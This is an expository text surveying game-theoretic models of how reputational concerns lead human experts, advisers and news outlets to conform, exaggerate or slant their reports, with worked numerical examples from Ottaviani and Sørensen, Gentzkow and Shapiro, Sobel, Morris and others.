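According to Ottaviani and Sørensen, experts lean toward the audience's opinion because they fear that the audience will attribute an extreme forecast to poor information. The audience uses any report to judge both the state and the expert's skill, and the report that makes her look best is rarely the honest one. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, for almost every combination of prior and payoff, an expert with continuous signals will not be exactly honest, provided that the signal and the outcome together reveal something about her skill.

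Experts report honestly, however, if the audience has no prior opinion, so that every state is equally likely, because there is then nothing to lean toward. They also report honestly if each expert either knows the exact number or has learned nothing, because any figure other than the one she has in mind would then have no chance of being exactly right.

Vague reports can still be honest. The growth forecaster can say "above 2%" or "below 2%". If her evidence is above 2%, she thinks growth above 2% is more likely and prefers the audience to judge her on that claim. If her evidence is exactly 2%, she is indifferent between the two reports. In the model of *Professional Advice*, experts can convey at most two distinct messages, so the audience learns the direction of an expert's evidence but not its strength. If the prior is too far to one side, the audience learns nothing.

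Ottaviani and Sørensen do not predict that published forecasts will be too close to the consensus when the audience is rational, because such an audience knows what "above 2%" means and, on average, draws the right conclusion from it. The audience loses detail, and in their model the experts gain nothing on average from this loss. The experts' urge to lean toward the consensus becomes a visible bias if the audience takes reports at face value, or if the expert makes the decision herself.

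This is hard to test because forecasts may prove unbiased when compared with outcomes even if the forecasters withheld some of their private evidence. To show this, a researcher would also need to know what that evidence was. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* challenges the theory by describing a case in which speakers stay honest because the audience has to choose between two of them.

### When advice determines what the audience finds out

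The audience can't always see the outcome, and sometimes the advice determines whether it can. If an adviser persuades a client not to invest in a start-up that nobody else funds, the client never learns whether it would have succeeded. Camara and Dupuis (2019), in *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction*, show that experts recommend inaction to avoid being judged. Gentzkow and Shapiro had already found that experts communicate less when the audience gets no feedback.

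Suppose the client is 70% sure that the start-up will fail. The experts are the same as before and do not know how skilled they are. One of them finds evidence that makes her 79% sure it will succeed. If she recommends it and the client invests, he will on average put her chance of being skilled at 44%, because there is a 21% chance that she will turn out to be wrong. If she advises against it, he never finds out whether she was right. Her advice agrees with what he already thought, which skilled experts' advice does slightly more often, so he puts her chance of being skilled at 53%. She therefore protects her reputation by advising against a start-up that she thinks will probably succeed.

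This is conformity in the strict sense, and it occurs at the same prior where verification had made experts honest. Camara and Dupuis expect it to hurt newcomers most. For example, a film critic who admires a film by a little-known director may still pan it, because few readers will then see the film and discover that the review was wrong. Recommending the film is riskier for the critic because more readers would see it and could disagree.

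A good reputation can make the problem worse. When an admired expert advises against a product, the audience stays away and never learns whether the advice was right. Some people will try the product anyway if the expert is less admired, and their experience can show whether she was right. Camara and Dupuis find a range of priors at which only the less admired expert is credible.

*Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* (Lukyanov and Vlasova, 2025) finds a similar pattern among experts who choose between recommending a safe option and a risky one. Only the risky option's outcome affects the expert's reputation. A senior expert who would gain 10 from a success and lose 30 from a failure recommends the risky option only when she is at least 75% sure it will succeed. A junior expert who would gain 20 or lose 20 needs to be only 50% sure. Paying the senior expert a bonus of 20 for a success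 would lower her threshold to 50% as well.

In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, the result that senior experts are more cautious depends on the assumption that, as reputation rises, the damage from a failure grows relative to the benefit of a success. They acknowledge that the pattern can reverse without this assumption. They also argue that senior experts are cautious partly because clients follow their advice more often, which makes their failures more visible. But the chance that the client follows the advice cancels out of their formula, since it scales the possible gain and the possible loss equally.

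Making the advice more public is no substitute for letting people see the outcome. *Anonymous Accountability* (2026) cites work by Prat and by Levy in which transparency is counterproductive because it encourages conformity.

### When contradicting the audience pays

One reader of the Overcoming Bias post objected that, where they had worked, disagreeing with management was more fashionable than agreeing, partly because engineers like to look cleverer than their bosses. The models so far allow for little of this, mainly because their experts do not know how good they are. Experts who did know might disagree to show off their ability.

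In the R and L example, suppose each expert knows whether she is skilled or less informed, and the client is now 85% sure of R and will see the outcome. A less informed expert who sees L still thinks R is more likely, by 59% to 41%. If every expert reported the state she thinks more likely, only skilled experts would say L. A correct L would then prove that the expert is skilled, while a correct R would leave her reputation at 50%. The less informed expert would rather take a 41% chance of a perfect reputation than a 59% chance of an average one, so she would say L against her own best guess.

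If all the less informed experts who saw L said L, saying it would no longer impress the client. In equilibrium, they say L 44% of the time. A correct L then earns a reputation of 74%, compared with 52% for a correct R, which makes up for the lower chance that L is right. These experts are *exaggerating*, because they move further from the client's opinion than their evidence justifies.

The same thing can happen with numerical forecasts. An able forecaster trusts her evidence more, so she departs further from the consensus. Suppose able forecasters move 80% of the way from the consensus to what their evidence indicates, the others move only 20% of the way, and the two groups are the same size. The quantity being forecast has a variance of 1 around the consensus. If the audience takes forecasts as honest best estimates, then before it knows the outcome, it gives a forecaster who repeats the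 consensus a 33% chance of being able, and one whose forecast is 1 away from the consensus a 77% chance.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that experts who know how able they are still have an incentive to exaggerate, even if the audience will see the outcome. In their examples, however, these experts want to shade their reports toward the prior if the audience expects raw evidence instead of a best estimate.

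In a 1996 model by Prendergast and Lars Stole, exaggeration persists in equilibrium. The expert is a manager who makes the decision herself, and the people who judge her see her decision but not the true state. A bolder decision suggests better information, but she suffers a direct loss if it is too bold. Ottaviani and Sørensen point out that this loss is why her decisions can reveal exactly what she knows, which cheap talk about the same evidence could not do. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* lists Gilat Levy's 2004 model as another in which concern for reputation pushes people away from the audience's prior.

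So reputation favours dissent when experts know their own ability and the audience expects able experts to disagree with it more often. This effect also depends on how strong the audience's opinion is. In the R and L example with verification, a correct L earns no extra reward while the prior for R is below 80%, because the less informed experts also report whatever they see. Between 80% and about 89%, some of them say L even though they think R is more likely. Above that, L is too likely to be wrong, so they say R, which they also believe, and only the experts who know the answer say L.

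## What changes when some experts always tell the truth?

"Everyone says R" was an equilibrium of the reputation game because the client never heard L and could believe the worst of anyone who might say it. Suppose that one expert in a thousand is both skilled and truthful. She knows the state and reports it, whatever this does to her reputation. If all the others still say R, the client hears L in about three cases out of 10,000, always from one of these truthful experts. By Bayes' rule, he must now conclude that an expert who says L is certainly skilled. An expert who says R still has a reputation of about 50%, so all the others would rather say L, and "everyone says R" is no longer an equilibrium. "Everyone says L" fails for the same reason, because only truthful experts would then say R.

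Truthful experts have no such effect on colleagues who work for tips. Suppose the client tips for R, and 20% of experts know the state and report it anyway. In 100 cases, the truthful experts say R 14 times and L six times, and the others say R 80 times. The client therefore hears R in 94 cases, and it is correct in 70 of them, so hearing R raises his probability for R only from 70% to 74.5%. When he hears L, he can be certain it is true. He decides correctly in 76 cases instead of 70, entirely because of the truthful experts. The others don't imitate them, because the client tips for hearing R whether or not it is true, and they would gain only a good reputation by saying L. If half the experts were truthful, hearing R would raise his probability to 82%, and the rest would still say R every time.

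### Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspapers

In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) use a truthful type to explain why news outlets slant their reports toward their readers' opinions even when readers want only accuracy. In their model, a news firm knows whether it is high-quality or normal. A high-quality firm knows the true state and always reports it. A normal firm has a signal that is right more often than not, and can report whatever it likes. Readers see the report, decide what to do, and may later learn the true state. The more likely readers think the firm is to be high-quality, the higher its future profits.

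Gentzkow and Shapiro give the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably suspect that the newspaper has poor sources or poor judgement, even if he takes no pleasure in being agreed with. Poor sources are wrong more often than good ones, so a reader who is fairly sure he knows the truth expects poor sources to contradict him more often.

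Real audiences rate sources this way. In a 2002 Pew Research Center survey, nearly 30% of conservatives believed all or most of what Fox News reported, compared with less than 15% of liberals. For National Public Radio, the figures were under 20% of conservatives and over 35% of liberals. Gentzkow and Shapiro point out that people who cared only about accuracy would give the same ratings. We therefore can't tell from the ratings alone whether people like to see their beliefs confirmed, though researchers often treat such results as evidence that they do.

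### The example, step by step

The R and L example fits this model if all the skilled experts are truthful, the less informed ones are strategic, and each expert's payoff is the probability the client assigns to her being skilled. As before, half the experts are skilled, and the others have a signal that is right 80% of the time.

Suppose first that the less informed experts are honest. They then say R in 62% of cases and the skilled in 70%, so the client's estimates of skill are the same as in the earlier reputation game:

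after R: 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.62) = 0.530

after L: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.38) = 0.441

If he never learns the state, a less informed expert who sees L gains 0.089 by saying R instead.

As less informed experts say R more often after an L signal, R becomes less impressive and L becomes more impressive. The two reports earn the same reputation when less informed experts say R as often as skilled experts do, which is in 70% of cases. Less informed experts get 62 R signals and 38 L signals in every 100 cases, so to reach 70 they say R after 8 of the 38 L signals, or about 21% of them. The share of skilled experts does not affect this figure, even if it is only one in a thousand.

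Without verification, this is one of several equilibria. Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that even very rare verification leaves only this one, in which the client learns from every report. An expert who has seen R is more likely to be right if she reports R than one who has seen L, so if there is any chance that the client will find out whether the report was right, the two cannot both be indifferent between reporting R and L. The expert who has seen R always reports it, and the one who has seen L sometimes misreports.

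Now suppose that the client does learn the state. As before, a wrong report lowers an expert's reputation to 0, and a correct one raises it to 0.556 if the less informed experts are honest. A less informed expert who has seen L thinks L is true with probability 0.632 and R with probability 0.368. On average, she gets

from saying L: 0.632 × 0.556 = 0.351

from saying R: 0.368 × 0.556 = 0.205

So if the client will learn the state, saying R costs her 0.146, and if he won't, it gains her 0.089. With a verification probability of *v*, the gain and the loss balance when

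0.089 × (1 − *v*) = 0.146 × *v*

which gives a *v* of about 0.38. Above that, she reports honestly. Below it, the less informed experts misreport some of their L signals, about 5% of them when *v* is 0.3 and 11% when *v* is 0.2.

| Prior for R, shared by client and expert | L signals reported as R when verification is very rare | Verification probability above which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 9% | 14% |
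| 70% | 21% | 38% |
| 75% | 29% | 60% |
| 79% | 36% | 90% |

Stronger opinions make the problem worse because R becomes a better sign of skill, and because an expert who has seen L becomes less sure that L is true, so she worries less that the facts will contradict a report of R. Verification is therefore least effective where experts slant most. These figures also depend on the client being equally likely to learn the state after either report, although in practice he may be quicker to check a surprising one.

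The slant does little damage at a prior of 70%, lowering the share of cases the client decides correctly from 90% to 89%. But on average nobody benefits from it. Once readers expect a firm to slant, slanting gives it no better reputation than honesty would, and readers will pay less for its news. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that, when high-quality firms are rare, a firm would make more money if it had to tell the truth.

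### Rivals as a source of verification

A client who can't observe the state may still read about it elsewhere. In an extension of the model, one firm has a scoop and reports first. Its rivals then learn the truth and publish follow-up reports, and the more rivals there are, the more likely a reader is to see at least one follow-up. The rivals report honestly because they know the facts and have their own reputations to protect. In the R and L example, if events reveal the state to 10% of clients and a third of the others read a follow-up, 40% of clients learn the state, which is enough to keep the first firm honest.

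This fails if one company owns all the firms and they all have the same quality. A follow-up that contradicted the first report would then prove that the whole company was of normal quality, so the follow-ups always confirm it, and ten newspapers provide no more of a check than one. Gentzkow and Shapiro also admit that rivals who profit from damaging the first firm might lie about it. But hostility helps if rivals can publish only what they can prove and proof is expensive, because they will pay for proof only when the first firm was wrong.

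Competition can also divide readers. Suppose there are two newspapers, and half of the readers are 70% sure of R while the other half are 70% sure of L. In one equilibrium, each group has its own paper, which slants toward that group as a monopolist would. When verification is very rare, readers who lean toward R expect a normal paper to be right 78% of the time if it slants toward R, but only 69% if it slants toward L. They choose the paper that slants their way because they want accuracy.

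In other equilibria, all readers share one honest paper or divide evenly between two honest ones. A paper with equal numbers of both kinds of reader has to be honest. Reporting R raises its reputation with one group and lowers it with the other, and reporting L does the reverse. Neither report is better for its average reputation, so the chance that readers will learn the truth is enough to make it report honestly. More competitors therefore improve reporting if readers see more than one of them, or if each paper has a mixed readership. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, by contrast, readers enjoy confirmation, and competition brings reports closer to what readers already believe.

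### Evidence on verification and competition

People have firm expectations about the weather, such as no snow in New Mexico in July, but they also see the actual weather the next day. When forecasters give a 20% chance of rain, it rains about 20% of the time. Gentzkow and Shapiro recognise that this accuracy may be because people act on weather forecasts and would not tolerate pleasant errors, so they also look at sport, where readers' emotions are strong and little depends on the forecast. If newspapers simply told readers what they hoped to hear, the sports editors of the *New York Times* would have favoured both New York football teams. Between 1994 and 2000, allowing for the betting odds, they picked the Giants more often than the average team and the Jets less often.

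This is reasonable evidence against a pure approval payoff, at least for sports pages. The theory also predicts that the same editors would slant their picks if nobody published the scores, which this evidence doesn't show.

To study competition, Gentzkow and Shapiro used recordings of local television news from 58 American markets in the month before the 2000 election. They measured how unequally stations divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore. Each additional station in a market was associated with a fall in inequality roughly equal to moving from a 60–40 split to a 56–44 split. The result held when they controlled for region, population and income. But this measure does not show whether coverage was accurate or whether a station favoured the candidate its viewers preferred. Markets with many stations may also differ from others in ways these controls miss.

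### Enemies who behave like friends

In the newspaper model, reputation is valuable because of the future, but the future is not modelled explicitly. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models it as repeated meetings between the same adviser and client. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, whose interests are opposed to the client's. The client finds out after each meeting whether the advice was right. According to the summary in *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022), the enemy first builds a reputation as a friend and then times her deceit to gain as much as possible.

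Suppose a client meets an adviser twice, with two equally likely states each time, and there is an 80% chance that the adviser is a friend, who always tells the truth. Otherwise she is an enemy, who gains whatever the client loses by choosing wrongly. A wrong choice loses him 1,000 at the first meeting and 5,000 at the second. If an enemy lies at the first meeting, she gains 1,000, but the client then knows she is an enemy and ignores her. He can only guess at the second meeting, so she gains 2,500 on average there, for a total of 3,500. If she tells the truth at the first meeting, he still trusts her at the second, when she lies and gains 5,000. She therefore acts like a friend until the larger decision. If the second decision involved only 1,500, she would lie at the first meeting, because 1,000 plus 750 is more than 1,500.

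The client benefits from the existence of friends even when he is dealing with an enemy, because the enemy gives him correct advice at the first meeting. But here he can't use a record of good advice on small matters to predict the advice he will get on large ones, because friends and enemies have the same record.

In Sobel's model, one lie exposes an enemy because a friend is never wrong. *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends the model to advisers with imperfect information, such as company insiders and financial gurus. Suppose the adviser's signal is right 80% of the time, friends report it, and enemies report the opposite. Friends are then wrong 20% of the time and enemies 80%. If the public is initially 80% sure that the adviser is a friend, one wrong report lowers that to 50%, rather than to 0 as in Sobel's model, and one correct report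 raises it to 94%. An enemy can blame bad luck, recover her reputation with some honest reports, and lie again. Benabou and Laroque conclude that such advisers can manipulate prices repeatedly without the public ever being sure, and that rules against insider trading may therefore be necessary.

The adviser whom a strategic sender imitates need not be perfectly honest either. Mathevet and colleagues consider a health agency that wants the public always to take precautions, while the public wants to take them only when the risk of infection is high. Suppose the risk is high 30% of the time. If the agency could commit to a rule, its best choice would be to warn the public whenever the risk was high and 43% of the time when it was low. Warnings would then be correct half the time, just enough for the public to follow them.

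Mathevet and colleagues assume that some agencies follow a fixed rule with fewer false alarms than this, and that strategic agencies can imitate them. In the equilibria that are best for it, a strategic agency generally lies more often as its reputation improves. With a very good reputation, it issues a warning every time, and the public still obeys. If the agency is extremely patient, its rate of false alarms approaches 43% at almost any reputation, as if it could bind itself to a rule.

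### Honest people who avoid a subject

The truthful experts in the R and L example have to say L whenever L is true. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) shows how much this requirement matters. In its model, a firm tells each customer what quality it intends to supply. An honest firm can choose what to promise but always keeps its promises, while an opportunistic firm can break them. Later customers see whether the firm has kept its promises.

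Having some honest firms does not guarantee a good outcome here. Suppose customers believe that only opportunists promise high quality. An honest firm would then lose by promising it, so it promises low quality, supplies low quality and sells nothing. Because no honest firm promises high quality, customers never see their belief proved wrong. This is much like "everyone says R", except that some firms are honest.

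The bad equilibrium disappears if the firm occasionally cannot choose its quality, for instance because an inspection forces it to supply high quality or an illness prevents it from doing so. Each promise then sometimes comes from an honest firm, and customers who distrust a promise will see the firm keep it and learn to trust such promises. In one of Fudenberg and colleagues' examples, high quality is worth supplying half the time, so the firm's ideal average payoff is 0.5, but it gets 0 in the bad equilibrium. If in each period there is a 1% chance that the firm can supply only high quality and a 1% chance that it can supply only low quality, a patient firm gets at least 0.46 in every equilibrium.

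For advice, this means an honest expert who can decline to comment helps less than one who has to answer. When experts who see L stay silent to avoid trouble, L can keep its bad reputation even if they are honest.

### Honest senders and naive receivers

Advisers who always tell the truth also change the outcome when the other advisers want a particular decision instead of a good reputation. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the adviser wants the client to put more into stocks than the client should. Chen (2011), in *Perturbed communication games with honest senders and naive receivers*, adds some advisers who always state the right figure and some clients who always do what the adviser tells them.

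The strategic advisers exaggerate because naive clients will act on whatever figure they name. Strategic clients know this and are sceptical of high figures. Because nobody can recommend putting more than 100% into stocks, exaggerated claims cluster near the top. Chen also finds that a strategic client may respond to a higher recommendation by putting less into stocks. Exaggeration is most common at the highest figures, so a slightly lower one can be more credible. A strategic adviser may still prefer the higher figure because naive clients will follow it.

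Chen then lets the fractions of honest advisers and naive clients shrink toward zero. Among equilibria where advisers never name a lower figure for a higher state, the limit is a most informative equilibrium of the original game rather than babbling. With the earlier bias of 0.1, the client would learn whether the right share is above or below 0.3. As in the newspaper model, a tiny fraction of people who follow fixed rules is enough to rule out the uninformative outcome.

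In this limit, the strategic advisers send only the top messages. If advisers had to name whole percentages, the strategic ones might say "99%" to mean "low" and "100%" to mean "high". The client would understand them, but anyone who compared their figures with the truth would conclude that they were very dishonest.

### Can a modeller simply assume honesty?

All these results assume that some experts are honest. Morris (1997), in the working paper that preceded *Political Correctness*, made this point about Sobel and about Benabou and Laroque. A good adviser who cares only about the client may still have a reason to lie, because the client will ignore her future advice if he thinks she is a bad adviser. Whether she does depends on what bad advisers are like. If they want the opposite of what the client wants, as in Sobel's model, telling the truth improves her reputation, so it is safe to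 assume she is honest. If they are honest but poorly informed, she is tempted to lie only about very surprising findings. If they always want the same decision, she may have to avoid recommending it even when it is right.

Gentzkow and Shapiro find that their equilibrium still holds if high-quality firms may also lie. A firm that is certain of the state has more to lose from misreporting it than one that is unsure, so it strictly prefers to be honest if there is any chance of verification. But there is again an equilibrium in which every firm says R, supported by the belief that only a normal firm would say L. This equilibrium passes the stability test that Gentzkow and Shapiro use to eliminate others. They set it aside as uninteresting because its reports would be worthless to readers, but that doesn't explain how firms would move to a different equilibrium. Assuming that some firms always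 tell the truth rules it out.

One reply is that honesty needs no special explanation if lying is costly. An expert who would pay more than 10 to avoid lying will refuse a tip of 10 for a false R, and is in effect a truthful type. The cost can also come from outside, as in Kartik's example of stock analysts whose employers do business with the companies they rate. These analysts have a reason to inflate their ratings, but doing so costs them more when their pay depends more on accuracy.

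Even small costs can have large effects. Kartik, Marco Ottaviani and Francesco Squintani showed in 2007 that the receiver can learn the state exactly, however small the cost of lying, provided that there is no limit to how far the sender can exaggerate. Suppose a manager knows her division's profit and wants head office to believe that it is higher by *b*. Her loss is the square of the distance between what head office believes and what she wants it to believe, plus *k* times the square of her lie. If head office expects every manager to exaggerate by *c*, it subtracts *c* from each report. Exaggerating by slightly more than *c* then reduces her first loss at a rate of 2*b* and increases the cost of lying at a rate of 2*kc*. These are equal when

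*c* = *b* / *k*

With *b* at 1 million and *k* at 0.5, every manager overstates her profit by 2 million, and head office subtracts 2 million to get the true figure. Halving the cost of lying would double the exaggeration, but head office could still work out the true profit.

When there is a highest possible claim, as there is for a share of savings, senders near the top can't exaggerate much further. Kartik shows that some of them send the same messages as one another however high the cost of lying, though exaggeration nearly disappears when the cost is very high. When the cost is very low, many senders make the same extremely inflated claims. Models with a cost of lying also leave some doubt about which equilibrium to expect. Vaccari (2023) finds that the equilibria best for the receiver require him to believe that a surprising message comes from a sender who has deliberately harmed himself.

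There is also direct evidence that some people are honest. Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments by Uri Gneezy and others in which many people prefer to tell the truth, and Kartik cites experiments in which senders reveal more than cheap-talk theory predicts. Many of these results need only a very small share of truthful experts, so assuming that some exist is not a strong assumption.

The assumption that the truthful experts are skilled is stronger. Suppose that 20% of the skilled experts and 20% of the less informed ones in the R and L example always report what they see, and that the client never learns the state. If all the others say R, only truthful experts say L, but the less informed see L more often than the skilled do. The client therefore puts the chance that an expert is skilled at 44% after L and just over 50% after R, so the strategic experts are right to keep saying R.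 The client hears L regularly but keeps his low opinion of those who say it. For L to become the better sign of skill, the skilled would have to be at least 27% more likely to be truthful than the less informed. An aversion to lying unrelated to ability would not be enough, although it would be if the client valued honesty instead of skill.

Verification gives skilled experts their own reason to be more truthful. In this version of the example, if the client learns the state at least half the time, skilled strategic experts who see L do better by saying L, because they are certain that their report will match the state. Less informed strategic experts who see L still prefer to say R.

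## What changes when some experts always give the same message?

Experts who follow a fixed rule can be dishonest. Some advisers praise every investment, some predict a crash every year, and some have no idea and guess. In the R and L example, suppose 30% of experts follow such a rule. The other 70% are strategic and know the state, and each wants only to convince the client that she is not one of the 30%. The client is 70% sure of R, as before, and never learns what the shares did.

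### Flatterers, contrarians and guessers

Take flatterers first, who always say R to this client. If the informed experts report honestly, he hears R from them in 49% of all cases and from flatterers in 30%. He hears L only from informed experts. The probability that an expert is not a flatterer is therefore

after R: 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.30) = 0.62

after L: 0.21 / 0.21 = 1

An informed expert who sees R does better to say L. Once all the informed experts say L, only flatterers say R, so no informed expert has a reason to switch back. The client can identify every flatterer, but he learns nothing from the informed experts' knowledge and puts the probability of R at 70% whichever message he hears. The informed experts contradict him even though he is right 70% of the time. There is no other equilibrium, because flatterers never say L, so an expert who says L always earns a perfect reputation.

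Unskilled contrarians, who always say L, have the opposite effect. Saying R now proves that an expert is informed, so all the informed experts say R, which is the client's own opinion.

Guessers choose R or L with equal probability. If all the informed experts say R, the client hears L in 15% of cases, always from a guesser, so he can infer by Bayes' rule that anyone who says L is uninformed. Unlike in the earlier reputation game, he bases his low opinion of experts who say L on messages he actually hears. This would be true even if only one expert in a thousand guessed.

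| What 30% of experts do | Reputation after R if the rest are honest | Reputation after L if the rest are honest | What the rest say in equilibrium | Correct decisions if the rest are honest | Correct decisions in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always say R | 62% | 100% | L | 91% | 70% |
| Always say L | 100% | 41% | R | 79% | 70% |
| Guess | 77% | 58% | All R or all L | 85% | 70% |

There is also an equilibrium in which all the informed experts say L and only guessers say R, so the presence of guessers doesn't determine which word the informed experts choose. In a third kind of equilibrium, the informed experts say each word half the time, so that both words earn the same reputation. Even the most informative version raises the share of correct decisions only to 71%, and it is fragile. If a few more experts said R, R would earn the better reputation and the rest would switch to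 it. Still, a client who started out expecting honesty would think better of experts who said R, so conformity to his opinion is the more natural outcome.

Guessers can also cancel the effect of truthful experts. In the earlier game, where half the experts were skilled, one skilled and truthful expert in a thousand was enough to rule out "everyone says R". If there are also some unskilled guessers, the truthful experts must outnumber them by more than five to three to rule it out. Otherwise an unexpected L is more likely to come from a guesser, and the strategic experts are right to avoid saying L.

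If the client later sees what the shares did, honesty becomes an equilibrium among guessers, because an honest informed expert is always right and a guesser is right only half the time. Verification doesn't help with flatterers, because a flatterer never says L, so even a wrong L proves that the expert isn't a flatterer. Likewise, a wrong R proves that she isn't a contrarian.

Honesty is easier to sustain when the expert cares about the client's decision. With 30% flatterers, an informed expert who sees R gains 38 percentage points of reputation by saying L, but the client then chooses wrongly. If a correct decision is worth more to her than that gain, honesty is an equilibrium. With one flatterer in a thousand, she would gain only about 0.14 points by lying, so even a slight concern for the client is enough to keep her honest. But "all informed experts say L" remains an equilibrium however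 much she cares, because saying R would make her look like a flatterer without changing the client's decision.

### Morris's good adviser

In *Political Correctness*, Morris gives experts a more sympathetic reason to protect their reputations. A good adviser wants what the client wants, now and later, and may lie now so that the client will believe her later. Morris's opening example is a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She is not racist, but a racist would also oppose affirmative action. If she says so, the policy maker will suspect her of racism and discount her advice on other subjects.

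The model also applies to a financial adviser who may have surplus stock to sell. She and a client meet twice, each time about a new asset that is equally likely to do well or badly. She receives a signal that is right with probability γ, and she says either "buy" or "avoid". The client does best to invest a share of his money equal to the probability that the asset will do well. He initially believes that she is good with probability λ and biased with probability 1 − λ. A biased adviser always wants him to invest more. Before the second meeting, he sees how the first asset performed.

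To solve such a game by backward induction, one starts with the last meeting, where neither kind of adviser has a reputation to protect. The good adviser reports her signal and the biased one says "buy". (Babbling is possible too, but reputation would then be worthless, so Morris assumes that the client listens.) Only a good adviser with a bad signal says "avoid", so the client invests 1 − γ. After "buy", he has to allow for both kinds:

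share invested after "buy" = (1 − λ + λγ) / (2 − λ)

If the adviser's signal has an accuracy of 0.8 and her reputation is 0.5, the investor invests 0.2 after "avoid" and 0.6 after "buy". He would invest 0.8 after "buy" if he were sure that she was good, and 0.5 if he were sure that she was biased. Both kinds of adviser therefore want a good reputation before the last meeting, the biased one so that he will invest more and the good one so that he will act on a sincere "buy".

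Now take the first meeting, with the same numbers, and suppose that good advisers are honest and biased ones always say "buy". The client then revises the probability that the adviser is good from 50% to

- 100% if she says "avoid", however the asset performs
- 44% if she says "buy" and the asset does well
- 17% if she says "buy" and the asset does badly

A good adviser who recommends an asset loses reputation even if the recommendation turns out to be right, though less than if it had been wrong. Morris proves that in every informative equilibrium, the message biased advisers prefer lowers an adviser's reputation and the other message raises it, whatever happens afterwards.

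A good adviser with a good signal therefore has to weigh today's decision against the one at the second meeting. If she says "buy", the expected squared error of today's investment is 0.20, compared with 0.52 if she says "avoid". But saying "avoid" would make the client trust her completely, which would reduce the expected error at the second meeting by about 0.026. She will be honest unless the second decision matters more than about 12 times as much as the first. Biased advisers who care equally about the two decisions always say "buy", because it gains them 0.4 today and loses them at most 0.26 at the second meeting.

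### Why caring more about reputation ends in babbling

If the second decision matters much more than that, some good advisers will say "avoid" after a good signal. Suppose they truthfully report only one good signal in ten, while biased advisers still always say "buy". The client then invests 51% after "buy" and 48% after "avoid". A false "avoid" now does almost no harm to today's decision, so a good adviser has even less reason to be honest. Saying "buy" also gains the biased adviser little and nearly proves her bias. She will start saying "avoid" too, unless today's decision matters nearly ten times as much to her as tomorrow's.

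Good advisers who care a great deal about the future will say "buy" only if the penalty for saying it is tiny. The penalty is tiny only if biased advisers say "buy" hardly more often than good ones do. But "buy" would then be persuasive and carry almost no penalty, so biased advisers would say it every time. This contradiction leaves babbling as the only equilibrium.

Morris calls this paradoxical. In a model like Spence's, workers who are keener to stand out have more reason to pay for a degree, and the degree still costs as much. In Morris's model, the deterrent to saying "avoid" is the harm it does to today's decision, and that harm shrinks as more good advisers say it. If the good adviser made the investment herself, she could still distinguish herself from the biased one by investing little enough.

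The result guarantees babbling only when today's decision is unimportant compared with later ones, which is also when lost advice does the least damage. An adviser should therefore be more candid about a client's pension than about a minor purchase. The client also allows for the advisers' habits, so the lost information doesn't bias his investments, and he still invests half his money on average.

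### Whether the client should remember

Morris compares a client who remembers the first meeting with a series of clients who know nothing about earlier meetings. Memory affects the quality of decisions in three ways. Biased advisers sometimes tell the truth to protect their reputations (the *discipline effect*), and the client learns which kind of adviser he has and can use her later advice better (the *sorting effect*). Both effects help him, but good advisers may lie, which hurts him (the *political correctness effect*).

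In the example with equally important decisions, good advisers are honest and biased ones are not disciplined, so the client benefits only from sorting, which lowers his average squared error at the second meeting from 0.220 to 0.213. If good advisers care so much about the second decision that advice at the first meeting becomes babbling, his error at that meeting rises from 0.22 to 0.25, and he learns nothing about the adviser to use later. He would then do better if he could promise to forget what she said, but in Morris's model he cannot make that promise.

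### A biased adviser is not a fixed type

The biased adviser resembles the flatterer, but she is strategic. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, point out that the line between fixed and strategic types is blurred, because a modeller can give a strategic type payoffs that make her follow a rule. But the rule must be best for her in the whole repeated game, not just in a single round. Saying "buy" is certain to be best for the biased adviser only at the last meeting.

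The discipline effect exists because the biased adviser can choose her message. In one of Morris's examples, the signal is right 75% of the time and the second decision matters ten times as much to her as the first. She sometimes says "avoid", mostly when her reputation is middling. When her reputation is very good or very bad, one more report will hardly change it, so she usually says "buy".

Her freedom also makes the worst outcome worse. When Morris's advisers babble, the client learns neither the state nor the adviser's type, whereas a client surrounded by flatterers learned nothing about the shares but found out who the flatterers were. But if advisers always knew how the asset would perform, even biased ones could be honest at the first meeting, because the client could take any mistake as proof of bias. He could not draw that conclusion about a flatterer, who never says L.

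Morris's client starts with no opinion, and what a good adviser avoids saying depends only on which bias the client suspects. The social scientist endorses affirmative action because the policy maker fears racist advisers, and this looks to an observer like deference to accepted opinion. A client who likes an asset but fears salespeople will hear his adviser criticise it. The same motive therefore produces conformity in one case and contradiction in the other. If the client fears biases in both directions equally, good advisers can be honest, at least when there are only two signals. With more signals, Morris expects messages to cluster in the middle, as in Bernheim's model of conformity.

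Morris notes that the analysis is the same if the biased adviser shares the client's interests but is certain, whatever her evidence, that the asset will do well. A good adviser then avoids saying "buy" so that the client doesn't mistake her for someone who would say it regardless of the evidence.

### When advisers have more than bias to hide

Advisers need not babble if the client is also unsure how competent they are. Pavesi and Scotti (2017), in *Good Lies*, study advisers who may be biased, may be poorly informed, and do not know their own ability. Both biased and unbiased advisers can be honest if they care enough about being hired again, because an honest report gives them the best chance of being right.

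The drawback of this honesty is that when biased and unbiased advisers behave the same way, the client learns about their ability but not their integrity. Pavesi and Scotti find that the client can be better off if biased advisers sometimes lie now, provided that later decisions matter enough and most advisers are competent. The lies lead him to make some wrong decisions at first, but they help him identify and replace the biased advisers.

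Even lying by unbiased advisers can help. Suppose a patient leaves any doctor who recommends a treatment that the doctor would profit from. Unbiased doctors never recommend it, even to patients who need it, while some biased doctors recommend it for the profit and lose the patient. If the patient expects more serious illnesses later, this can be better for him than honest advice from every doctor now. But Pavesi and Scotti show that the same strong concern for reputation among doctors can lead to either this outcome or full honesty.

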